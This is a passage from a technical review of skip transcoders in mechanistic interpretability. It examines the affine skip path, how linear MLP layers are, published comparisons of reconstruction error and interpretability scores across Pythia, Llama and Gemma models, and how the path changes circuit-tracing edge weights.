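| $x/2$ | $\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four solutions are exact, with skip weights of 0, 1 and 1/2. Only the last row matches the usual account, in which the path carries the linear part and the latents carry the nonlinear part. But its L0 is twice that of the other exact solutions, because every input activates one of its two latents. In this example, a sparsity constraint therefore favors solutions in which the latent carries a linear part.

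### Fitting the linear map first

One could force the cleaner division by fitting $B$ with regression, freezing it, and training the latents on the remainder $r$. The affine path could then be interpreted without reference to the latents, because $B$ would be the same for every transcoder of that layer fitted on the same data, regardless of the number of latents or the sparsity. A jointly trained $W_{\text{skip}}$ captures only what remains for a linear map to fit given a particular set of latents.

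The price is a higher loss. With $W_{\text{skip}}$ frozen at $B$, nothing cancels the linear part of the sparse output, and the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r - s\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|C(x - \bar x)\|^2$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean input. The new second term penalises latents for any linear signal. In the ReLU example, the latents would have to produce $|x|/2$ up to a constant. Two latents can do this exactly, but one latent, even with the best choice of bias, leaves about 17% of the variance of $y$ unexplained. Joint training fits the same layer perfectly with one.

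Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, prove closely related formulas. They study ReLU networks with a single output, no biases and Gaussian inputs, trained to imitate another network of the same kind. The best skip is the target network's linear part minus the linear part of the trained units, and any other skip increases their loss by half its squared distance from the best one.

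The main theorem from Zimmermann and colleagues points to a possible second benefit of joint training. A spurious local minimum is a point where no small change to the weights reduces the loss, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. For target networks with positive output weights and input directions that all lie in one plane, they show that a learned linear skip removes every such minimum with non-negative output weights, provided the trained network is at least as wide as the target. They also construct a target with three hidden neurons for which, without the skip, spurious minima remain at every width from three up. The skip helps because the units would otherwise have to match both the linear and nonlinear parts of the target, and an adjustment that improves one match can worsen the other.

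A skip transcoder might therefore reach a lower error partly because its latents are easier to train. The theorem is far from proving this, because its assumptions don't cover the vector outputs with entries of both signs, the thousands of input directions or the sparsity constraint that transcoders have.

### Mirror images and opposed pairs

The two solutions with a single latent in the table are an instance of a general identity, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = u + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$. For a latent with encoder vector $e$, encoder bias $b$ and decoder vector $d$, it gives

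$$d\,\mathrm{ReLU}(e \cdot x + b) = d\,e^\top x + b\,d + d\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-e \cdot x - b)$$

Reversing the sign of the latent's encoder vector and bias, while adding $d\,e^\top$ to $W_{\text{skip}}$ and $b\,d$ to $b_2$, therefore leaves the output exactly the same on every input. Each latent can be flipped independently, so a ReLU skip transcoder with $n$ latents is one of $2^n$ that compute the same function with different affine paths. A plain transcoder can't be rewritten this way because it has no linear path to absorb $d\,e^\top$.

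*Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?* (Mijoski and Karbevski, 2026) applies the same fact to ordinary MLPs. ReLU and GELU are each the sum of $z/2$ and an even function of $z$, so reversing the sign of a hidden unit's input weights changes the layer's output only by a linear term.

Members of the family all have the same squared error, but they usually differ in sparsity. Suppose the latent for semicolons inside academic citations fires on one token in a thousand. Its mirror image fires on the other 999, so no sparsity constraint would favor it. The choice between the two is close to arbitrary only for latents that fire on about half of all tokens. For these, a different training run might well produce the mirror image, with a different $W_{\text{skip}}$ to match.

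The swap is exact for ReLU latents. Under TopK, a mirror image that is active on almost every input would also push other latents out of the top $k$. Under JumpReLU, the mirror image of a latent with threshold $\theta$ needs the threshold $-\theta$, but the usual definition requires thresholds to be positive. TopK and JumpReLU therefore remove some of the ambiguity.

Opposed pairs of latents are a second source of ambiguity. A plain transcoder can use them to pass on a linear quantity, and the skip transcoder's formula also allows them. But deleting a pair with encoder vectors $\pm e$ and decoder vectors $\pm d$ and adding $d\,e^\top$ to $W_{\text{skip}}$ (with the matching change to the bias) leaves the output unchanged and frees a place for another active latent on every token, so sparsity again favors the affine path.

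Mijoski and Karbevski also count the extra hidden units a network needs to replace a skip connection. For ReLU and GELU layers of input width $d$ without biases, $d$ extra units are generically enough, and $d - 1$ are not. By this count, a plain transcoder for Pythia 160M would need only 768 latents beyond its existing 32,768, or about 2% more, to absorb $W_{\text{skip}}$. But the latents would have to work in opposed pairs, which would keep 768 of them active on every token, when the limit is 32.

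### How linear MLP layers are

How much this matters depends on the size of $r$ relative to $y$. If $r$ is small, a fixed matrix produces most of the layer's output and the latents only make corrections. The comparison has to use $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ alone, because $x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ looks nearly linear whenever the layer adds little to the residual stream.

*Jump to Conclusions* (2023) provided early evidence by replacing individual components of transformer blocks with fitted linear maps. This worked to some extent for every component, but replacing MLP layers did more harm than replacing attention.

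*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives the most detailed figures by layer. For each layer, Balogh fitted an affine map on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. He then replaced that one MLP layer with the map and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, on other text. Layer numbers start from zero.

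| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest to replace | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | layer 5, +0.4% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 of 32 | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513.2% |

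The preprint's text puts the degradation from replacing a middle-layer MLP with a linear map at under 4% in every model, but its own figures for Pythia 160M and 1B contradict this. The effect varies widely between models and doesn't follow size. Replacing any one layer of GPT-2 Large does little harm, while Pythia 2.8B performs very badly without the nonlinearity in its first layer. Balogh suspects the differences arise because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel and uses a different position encoding, but did not test this. Paulo and colleagues compared plain and skip transcoders on Pythia 160M, where a linear map alone does rather badly.

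The increase in loss from using a linear map also varies widely across tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, it is 0.003 for the median token and 0.45 at the 95th percentile. This is encouraging for the skip transcoder's design, because sparse latents are meant for corrections that matter on few tokens. However, the same words do not consistently need the nonlinearity. Balogh listed the tokens that needed it on one set of texts, and their loss increases on other texts had almost no correlation with those on the first set.

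Perplexity is an indirect measure of linearity, since replacing a layer that has little influence on the output barely raises perplexity, whatever the replacement. The preprint's stronger claim, that the nonlinearity in some layers is harmful, also has weak support. After Balogh replaced four layers of GPT-2 Medium with linear maps and fine-tuned the rest, perplexity fell by 10.2%, and by 13.5% with further training. But fine-tuning the original model without replacing any layers lowered it by 14.8%. Only a version that could still switch back to the original layers did better.

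*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) measures the remainder $r$ in GPT-2 small. Its average length rises from 8.2 in the second layer to 44.1 in the twelfth and last. The increase doesn't establish that later layers are less linear, because the lengths aren't scaled by the size of the output, which in the last layer averages between 70 and 194 for different groups of tokens.

On the tokens where the remainder $r$ was largest, Balogh tried to predict it with polynomials of degree two to seven in the 50 main directions of the input. The fits explained at most 6% of its variance in the tenth layer and 26% in the last. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear part works more like a set of switches than a smooth curve. If that is right, latents that turn on and off are a sensible way to represent it. But the specific arrangement of switching neurons he describes in GPT-2 small did not reappear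 in GPT-2 Medium or Large.

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) fits linear maps to whole transformer blocks, including both attention and MLP, and reports $R^2$, the share of the output that each fit explains. $R^2$ is about 0.95 throughout GPT-2. In Mistral 7B it rises from 0.17 in the first block to 0.58 in the sixteenth and 0.93 in the last. These values are hard to apply to MLP layers alone, partly because they include attention. The fits also used only 8,192 tokens for an input of 4,096 entries, and Salfati seems to have computed $R^2$ on those same tokens, which would make it too high. Finally, $1 - R^2$ is not an FVU here, because Salfati divides the error by the squared length of the output, while FVU divides it by the output's variance.

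Salfati also found that when he replaced several blocks one after another, $R^2$ dropped from 0.94 to 0.60 over five blocks, partly because each replacement changed the inputs to the next. This matters for $W_{\text{skip}}$ because its least-squares condition holds for the inputs seen in training. If transcoders replace earlier layers too, those inputs change, and the error may be correlated with them.

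GPT-2 and Pythia have ungated MLP layers, like the one in the formula at the start. Gemma, Llama and Mistral use gated layers, which multiply two functions of the input. Mijoski and Karbevski show that the usual gated layers without biases have a Jacobian of zero at $x = 0$, so they lack the built-in term $\tfrac12 W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}x$ that a GELU layer has. A linear function can still fit a gated layer well, but only because of where the model's actual inputs lie. We can therefore infer little from Balogh's figures about the Gemma 3 layers for which Google DeepMind released skip transcoders.

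### Trained paths and fitted maps

Nobody seems to have published the comparison that Paulo and colleagues left to future work. Belrose, a co-author of the skip transcoder paper, and Rigg provided the analytic half of it a few days after that paper, but they applied their formulas only to a small ReLU network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The FVU of the linear fit to that network rose sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while a quadratic fit still explained over 95% of the variance at the end of training. The linear fit was nevertheless causally relevant, since removing its four strongest components from the input images reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%.

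For a language model, the comparison would take a regression on a few million tokens. At the optimum, the gap between $W_{\text{skip}}$ and $B$ is $C$, the linear work that the latents do, so a gap does not mean that training failed. Comparing the two matrices entry by entry would be misleading, because transformer activations vary much more in some directions than in others (Balogh gives condition numbers of $10^7$ to $10^8$). In the directions where $x$ hardly varies, gradient descent tends to leave $W_{\text{skip}}$ near zero, and regression can return almost any value. A fairer measure is the average of $\|(B - W_{\text{skip}})(x - \bar x)\|^2$ over real tokens, as a share of the variance of $y$. It would be zero if the usual account were exactly true.

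The closest test is an experiment on Gemma 3 4B in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer on each token and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. This replacement had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but a much higher FVU. Adding a learned skip connection from the layer's input reduced the FVU without improving the KL divergence, so in this setting the additional linear part of the layer's output that the skip captured had no measurable effect on the model's predictions.

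This need not carry over to skip transcoders, whose latents train together with the path, whereas the neurons in this experiment already existed. But it plausibly might, because least squares gives priority to the directions in which the output varies most, and these may not be the ones that matter. In GPT-2, Salfati found that eight directions out of 768 held about 95% of the variance in the residual stream. Keeping only those eight in six of the blocks raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

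## Effects on reconstruction error and on the interpretability of latents

A skip transcoder with $W_{\text{skip}} = 0$ is a plain transcoder, so with ideal training the affine path cannot raise the squared error. Only experiments can show how far the error falls, whether the language model's predictions improve with it, and whether the latents stay as easy to interpret. Most of the evidence comes from the January 2025 paper by Paulo and colleagues, which compares SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders as sparse replacements for an MLP layer.

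They trained all three on Pythia 160M, and SAEs and skip transcoders on Pythia 410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The number of latents ranged from 32,768 to 131,072, with $k$ at 32, 64 or 128. Each training run used 8 billion tokens, from the Pile for the Pythia models and from RedPajama v2 for the other two. The SAEs reconstruct the MLP layer's output, so all three kinds of replacement approximate the same vector. Dunefsky and colleagues had also used SAEs of this kind, since comparing losses makes most sense when both methods replace the same activations.

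To score a latent, Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens on which the latent fires, four from each tenth of its activation distribution, and asked for an explanation. The same model then judged 50 passages on which the latent fires and 50 on which it doesn't, so random guessing would be right half the time. They scored about 500 latents for detection and fuzzing, but only 50 for simulation, which takes more compute. They measured the increase in cross-entropy on half a million tokens of web text.

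In the table, the loss increase is a percentage, presumably of the original model's loss, and a dash marks a missing score.

| Model | Latents | $k$ | Replacement | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Simulation | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | SAE | 74.6 | 70.2 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | Plain transcoder | 85.4 | 78.7 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
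| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | SAE | 71.8 | 67.2 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | Plain transcoder | 83.7 | 77.5 | – | 1.46 |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | Skip transcoder | 86.9 | 81.1 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | SAE | 78.4 | 72.7 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | Skip transcoder | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
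| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | SAE | 77.2 | 71.7 | 0.34 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | Skip transcoder | 85.7 | 79.4 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | SAE | 80.5 | 75.8 | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | Skip transcoder | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

### With and without the path on Pythia 160M

Only the Pythia 160M rows separate the effect of the path from the effect of switching from an SAE to a transcoder. At $k = 32$, nearly all of the gain in interpretability comes from predicting the layer's output from its input, as a plain transcoder does. Switching to one raises the fuzzing score by 10.8 points, and the path adds another 1.0. The improvement in loss comes entirely from the path. The plain transcoder increases loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE does, and adding the path cuts that increase by 41%, to 0.73%.

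An appendix gives results for six layers of the same model. It doesn't state $k$, but the average loss increases are close to those in the rows for $k = 32$. The table below shows the appendix's figures for variance explained, converted into FVU.

| Layer | FVU, SAE | FVU, plain | FVU, skip | FVU removed by the path | Loss increase, plain to skip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 83% | 0.2 to 0.0 |
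| 2 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.147 | 24% | 1.4 to 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.241 | 0.257 | 0.126 | 51% | 1.2 to 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.135 | 39% | 1.2 to 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.122 | 0.148 | 0.097 | 34% | 1.3 to 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.156 | 0.112 | 28% | 1.7 to 1.3 |

The skip transcoder has the lowest FVU in all six layers, and the loss falls with it. This consistency is better evidence than a single average would be. Layer 0 is a special case because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives only the embedding of the current token. A transcoder with 32,768 latents can largely memorise one output for each common token.

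The paper does not test the affine path alone, so it does not show how much the latents add to it. Balogh's linear replacements for Pythia 160M allow a rough comparison, though Balogh used different text and fitted each map on just 10,000 tokens. At layer 5, a linear map raised perplexity by 8.6%, which adds 0.083 to the cross-entropy. If the model's loss is about 3, that is an increase of 2.8%, compared with 1.2% for a plain transcoder and 0.7% for a skip transcoder in the layers on either side. At layer 2, the same calculation gives about 26% for the linear map alone, yet adding a linear map to the latents lowers the loss increase from 1.4% to 1.0%. So a layer can be far from linear and still have a linear component that the latents approximate poorly.

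The results for $k = 64$ are less trustworthy. Doubling the number of active latents lowers the loss increase for the SAE and the skip transcoder, but for the plain transcoder it raises the loss increase from 1.23% to 1.46% and lowers the fuzzing and detection scores. More active latents should allow a better fit, so noise or a poor training run is a likely explanation. Alternatively, the squared error may have fallen, but with the remaining error in directions that matter more for the model's predictions. Paulo and colleagues don't discuss the plain transcoder's worse result, and their table has no error bars or repeated runs that could help explain it.

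The reversal exaggerates the benefit of the linear path. At $k = 64$, the path cuts the loss increase by 60%. If the plain transcoder had improved in proportion to the SAE, its loss increase would have been 0.88%, and the path would have cut that by 33%. The 41% cut at $k = 32$ is therefore the better estimate for this model, though it also seems to rest on one training run per method.

### The matched comparison in Gemma Scope 2

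McDougall and colleagues provide the other direct test, on gated MLP layers. They plot FVU against L0 with and without the linear path, for single-layer transcoders and for CLTs, and find that the path improves the trade-off for both. They don't quantify the improvement in the text or name the model in the plot, but the CLT curves must come from the 270M or the 1B model, the only two with CLTs.

The result for CLTs is new, since Paulo and colleagues tested only single-layer transcoders. A CLT latent can write to many layers, so it can carry a quantity forward more efficiently than a single-layer latent can. If that had been enough to handle the linear part of the MLPs' computation, adding the linear path would have made little difference.

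McDougall and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra parameters and to the ability to model linear behaviour without using latents. For the transcoders of Paulo and colleagues, the extra parameters are too few to matter much. Gemma Scope 2 also includes much narrower transcoders. In those with 16,384 latents, the linear path adds 3.5% to the weights for Gemma 3 1B and 16% for Gemma 3 27B, so part of any gain on the 27B model could come from the transcoder's larger size. A fair control would give the plain transcoder enough additional latents to match the number of weights.

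The comparison also covers only FVU. McDougall and colleagues report the increase in cross-entropy elsewhere in the paper, but not for transcoders with and without the path. That matters because *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found, for pruned neurons, that a skip connection can lower FVU without bringing the model's predictions any closer to the original. The appendix on Pythia 160M is therefore the only layer-by-layer evidence that adding the path to a transcoder also improves the model's predictions.

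### SAEs as a baseline

For the three larger models, Paulo and colleagues compare skip transcoders only with SAEs. A skip transcoder differs from an SAE both in predicting the MLP's output from the MLP's input and in having a linear path. Isolating the path's effect requires a plain transcoder, because an SAE's input is also its target, so an SAE with a linear path could learn the identity matrix and copy the target perfectly without any latents. On Pythia 410M, for instance, the loss increase falls from 0.49% with the SAE to 0.43% with the skip transcoder, but without a plain transcoder we can't tell whether the path had a large or small effect.

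On Gemma, the SAE explains only 16.5% to 21.6% of the variance in the four layers listed in the appendix, while the skip transcoder explains 67.1% to 81.7%. On Pythia 160M, the SAEs explain at least 75.9%. An SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct, so leaving about four fifths of the variance unexplained suggests that something went wrong in its training. Gemma shows the largest improvement among the bigger models, with the loss increase falling from 1.60% to 0.53%, but this probably overstates the advantage of skip transcoders.

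*Gemma Scope* (2024), the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, supports this suspicion. It reports that, on the same model, plain transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did at the same L0. It suggests, among other possible reasons, that transcoders may work less well with gated MLP layers and that JumpReLU may help SAEs more. Neither reason can explain why the plain transcoder also does worse than the SAE on Pythia 160M, where the MLP layers are ungated and all the replacements use TopK. Adding the affine path reverses that ranking, so the lack of a linear map is a plausible reason for at least part of the gap.

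Plain transcoders can do as well as SAEs, however. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders and SAEs with identical architectures in three blocks of FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model, for both the image and the text stream. In all six cases, the transcoders had a similar or modestly better trade-off between sparsity and error. These transcoders must have lacked a free affine path, because an SAE with the same architecture could have used it to copy its input.

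Transcoders also beat SAEs on every metric in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a model with known latents. The comparison covers several sparsity methods, with three random seeds for each. But the MLP layers in that model are sparse, with eight active units per token, so they have no dense linear part that a plain transcoder would struggle to reproduce. The result therefore supports transcoders in general but does not show whether adding a linear path helps.

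Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of transcoders with and without the linear path on vision or protein models. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), transcoders were tested on a set of icon images with two widely used vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They explain on average 92.2% of the variance in CLIP's MLP layers and 98.0% in DINOv2's, so any further change to the architecture could recover at most about 8% of the variance in CLIP and 2% in DINOv2.

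*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* provides a partial check on the Llama figures. It measured an FVU of 0.15 for a released skip transcoder with 131,072 latents, about two thirds of the way through Llama 3.2 1B. Paulo and colleagues report the equivalent of 0.16 at layer 10 of 16. The two papers share an author and may have used the same transcoder, so the agreement is stronger evidence that the measurement is accurate than that the method works.

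### The claim of a Pareto improvement

Paulo and colleagues call skip transcoders a "Pareto improvement", which means they are at least as good as the alternative on every measure and better on at least one. Here the measures are reconstruction error and interpretability. Tuning $k$, the number of active latents, usually improves one and worsens the other, because fewer active latents tend to be easier to interpret but reconstruct the layer less well.

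Their main figure plots the increase in cross-entropy against an interpretability score, the average of fuzzing and detection. It has a separate panel for each of three widths, with two or three values of $k$ in each, and according to its caption skip transcoders beat the alternatives on both measures at every width. The scores at $k = 32$ on Pythia 160M illustrate the claim:

| | Interpretability score (%) | Loss increase (%) |
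|---|---|---|
| SAE | 72.4 | 1.10 |
| Plain transcoder | 82.1 | 1.23 |
| Skip transcoder | 83.7 | 0.73 |

The skip transcoder improves on the SAE in both loss and interpretability. The plain transcoder isn't a Pareto improvement on the SAE because its loss is higher. For the larger models, the published results include just one width and one $k$ per model, so they show that one skip transcoder beats one SAE. An SAE with different settings could still do better on at least one measure.

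The more basic objection is that the two measures cover different things. The 0.73% loss increase is for the whole skip transcoder, including a matrix of 589,824 unlabelled weights. The interpretability score covers only the latents, and L0 doesn't count the matrix either. If we replaced the matrix with a copy of the original MLP layer and added a few clearly labelled latents that contribute nothing, the loss increase would be zero and the interpretability score perfect, but the result would explain nothing about the layer.

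The affine path can't take over the layer's work to that extent, because it has to apply the same map to every token. Still, the interpretability score doesn't measure any work that moves from the latents to the path. The results do support the narrower claim that adding the path lowers the loss without making the latents harder to label. Whether the transcoder as a whole becomes easier to understand depends on how much of the layer's work the path's matrix does and whether anyone can interpret that matrix.

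### What the interpretability scores can detect

The paper's abstract says that the path has "no effect on interpretability", but the caption of its main figure claims higher scores. In the table, fuzzing scores rise by 1.0 and 3.2 points and detection scores by 2.2 and 3.6. If individual latents' fuzzing scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between the means of two samples of 500 latents would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the gain of 1.0 could easily be chance. The gain of 3.2 would be too large for sampling noise alone, but it comes from the comparison at $k = 64$, where the plain transcoder may have trained badly. The safest conclusion is that the path does not visibly lower the scores. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* makes the same claim, but it comes from the same month and cites no separate comparison.

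The evidence that both kinds of transcoder have an advantage over SAEs is stronger. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations of transcoder latents are also more accurate at low activation strengths, where SAE latents often fire on unrelated text. The judge also made fewer false positives with transcoders, and the scores varied less from one latent to another.

Averaging over latents is a poor way to test the idea behind the linear path, though. Suppose that a plain transcoder used 20 of its 32,768 latents to model the linear part of the MLP, and that these fired on every token and had worthless labels. With $k = 32$, they would make up 62% of the active latents on each token. But a random sample of 500 latents would probably contain none of them, and even an average over all latents would lower the fuzzing score by only about 0.02 points because of them. If the score weighted each latent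 by how often it fires, the same 20 latents would lower it by about 22 points. The path could therefore greatly change what a researcher sees on a typical token while hardly changing the published score.

Paulo and colleagues plot how often the latents fire. The plain and skip transcoders look similar, and both have fewer high-frequency latents than the SAEs. This counts against the view that plain transcoders devote many latents to approximating the linear part of the MLP. It fits better with the other possibility, that they mostly leave that part in the error, which the skip path then reduces. However, a plot of tens of thousands of latents could easily hide twenty unusual ones, so counting the most frequent latents directly would be more informative.

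### Binary skip transcoders

Later in 2025, Quirke and colleagues showed how much the weighting can matter. They started from the skip transcoder and rounded every active latent to one, so that a latent can only be on or off:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{Binarise}\big[\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The reason for using binary latents was that many latents make sense only when they fire strongly. In one ordinary skip transcoder, for example, a latent fires inside Python documentation at most strengths, but at the lowest strengths it also fires on unrelated text. A binary latent is either on or off, so it can't encode extra information in how strongly it fires.

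Binary latents also make the affine path responsible for every gradual response to the input. A small change to $x$ that doesn't switch any latent on or off leaves the sparse part of the output unchanged, so the Jacobian of a binary skip transcoder is $W_{\text{skip}}$ on almost every input.

Quirke and colleagues tested the idea on SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. They scored each explanation by $F_1$, which combines the share of predicted firings that are correct with the share of real firings that are predicted. On the 135-million-parameter model, binary latents scored as well as or better than continuous ones in an unweighted average, but they increased cross-entropy more. When the average was weighted by how often each latent fires, the binary ones often scored worse. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear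 meaning, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into these frequent latents.

On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, binary latents still scored higher on fuzzing with the weighting, at 0.801 against 0.658. That result comes from a single run, whereas the smaller model had three random seeds per setting. Quirke and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend binary latents for most purposes.

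None of these experiments includes a transcoder without the affine path, so they can't measure the path's effect. They do show that an affine path doesn't by itself prevent frequently active, uninterpretable latents, and that an unweighted average of interpretability scores can hide them. The comparison of plain and skip transcoders has only unweighted scores.

Two other findings from the same paper limit what a high score shows. One binary latent got perfect scores for firing on words related to searching, even though it didn't fire on several such words in the passages that activated it. The test didn't detect this because its negative examples were random passages, few of which would mention searching. Quirke and colleagues also sorted the latents of one binary transcoder into groups by fuzzing score, with about the same number of firings in each group, and removed one group at a time.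 Most groups had nearly the same effect on the model's loss, and only two groups with very high scores stood out. A good average score therefore doesn't establish that the latents with the most effect on the loss are the ones with good labels.

### Sparse probing and feature absorption

Sparse probing tests latents without written explanations. It picks the few latents that best separate texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well a simple classifier does using only those. On Pythia 160M, Paulo and colleagues report average scores over six layers of 67.1 for SAEs, 68.1 for plain transcoders and 70.0 for skip transcoders. The skip transcoder beats the plain one in five layers, by up to 4.2 points, which is mild evidence that the linear path makes the latents more useful. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE scores higher than the skip transcoder in layers 10, 14 and 18, even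 though it reconstructs the output poorly. How well latents pick out a concept evidently doesn't depend much on reconstruction error.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* ran a larger version of the test, with 113 classification tasks and the model's own neurons as the baseline. With a single unit per task, the neurons of Gemma 2 2B had an average AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.872, compared with 0.802 for a released skip transcoder. On Llama 3.2 1B, the scores were 0.861 and 0.817. These gaps of 0.070 and 0.044 show no advantage over the dictionaries for other models, which scored between 0.028 and 0.052 below the neurons. However, this comparison is across different models, and a unit that merely correlates with the concept can also get a high probing score.

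Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate on an input it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words that start with L might not activate on "lion" because a separate latent for "lion" does. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on Pythia 160M, the skip transcoder has less absorption than the plain one in three layers and more in the other three. The margins of error are mostly between 10 and 30 points on a 100-point scale, so the results don't favor either design. Paulo and colleagues did not expect a benefit, since a transcoder has a different training target from an SAE but learns its latents in the same way.

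## How circuits are traced through the affine path

Paulo and colleagues, who proposed the skip transcoder, wrote that the added connection was unlikely to impede gradient-based circuit discovery, in which researchers use derivatives to measure how strongly one latent affects another. They ran no circuit experiments to check this. They were clearly right in one respect, because the derivative of a linear map is the same at every input, so a gradient can pass through $W_{\text{skip}}$ without approximation. But the meaning of a connection changes, because a signal from an early latent now goes through the affine path of every MLP layer on its way to a late one.

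### An edge with and without the path

Let latent $s$ belong to the transcoder at layer $a$ and latent $t$ to the transcoder at a later layer $b$, both at the same token, and leave attention out for now. With plain transcoders, the vector $z_s d_s$ reaches layer $b$ unchanged, and the edge from $s$ to $t$ is the product given earlier, with the normalization step written out:

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\; e_t^\top N^{(b)} d_s$$

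$N^{(b)}$ is the normalization before layer $b$. For RMSNorm, it becomes a fixed diagonal matrix once researchers hold the root mean square at its value on the prompt.

The MLP layers between $a$ and $b$ may also respond to $s$. In a plain transcoder, they can respond only through their own latents, and the graph then shows two edges, one from $s$ to the intermediate latent and one from that latent to $t$.

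A skip transcoder at an intermediate layer $m$ changes the residual stream $r$ to

$$r + f(N^{(m)}r) = \big(I + W^{(m)}N^{(m)}\big)\,r + \sum_i z_i d_i + b_2$$

where $W^{(m)}$ is short for that layer's $W_{\text{skip}}$. The latents in the sum have their own nodes and the bias is a constant. What happens to the signal from $s$ is therefore that each intermediate layer multiplies it by the matrix in brackets:

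$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\; e_t^\top N^{(b)} \big(I + W^{(b-1)}N^{(b-1)}\big)\cdots\big(I + W^{(a+1)}N^{(a+1)}\big)\,d_s$$

Layers $a$ and $b$ contribute no such factor. The affine path at layer $a$ acts on the layer's input, which $s$ has not yet changed. The encoder vector of $t$ acts on the input to layer $b$, before that layer's affine path has added its output. The formula for two latents in adjacent layers is therefore the same as for plain transcoders.

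In Ameisen and colleagues' method, each edge already sums over all linear routes through residual connections and attention heads. Skip transcoders add another kind of route.

A case with two entries shows the effect. Let $s$ have activation 1 and decoder vector $(1,0)$, let $t$ have encoder vector $(0,1)$, ignore normalization, and give every intermediate layer the same skip matrix:

$$W_{\text{skip}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I + W_{\text{skip}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

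Without the path, the edge weight is zero, because $s$ writes only to the first entry and $t$ responds only to the second. With it, one intermediate layer turns $(1,0)$ into $(1.2, 0.5)$, so the edge weight is 0.5. A second layer turns that into $(1.44, 1.1)$, raising the edge weight to 1.1. Each layer adds half of the first entry to the second and increases the first by a fifth, so the second layer adds 0.6 instead of 0.5.

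A plain transcoder may still capture the influence of $s$ despite the zero. If the original layer copies half of one entry into the other, the transcoder may have learned latents that do the copying, and the graph then shows the influence in two steps. If it has not learned such latents, the 0.5 comes from the layer's error node, and the graph does not link it back to $s$.

The path can also weaken an edge. If three intermediate layers each shrink the signal by a third, $8/27$ of it, or about 30%, reaches $t$, and the edge from $s$ in the skip transcoder's graph has that fraction of its full weight. In a plain transcoder's graph, the edge has its full weight, and negative edges from latents or error nodes in the three layers cancel about 70% of it.

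### One backward pass for each target

Nobody needs to multiply out the matrices for every pair of latents. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper on an open-source library of the same name, describe how to find all the edges into a target with one backward pass. The pass starts from the target's encoder vector at the input to its MLP layer and works down through the model. With the affine path included, the vector $g$ that the pass carries changes at each intermediate layer by

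$$g \;\leftarrow\; \big(I + W^{(m)}N^{(m)}\big)^\top g$$

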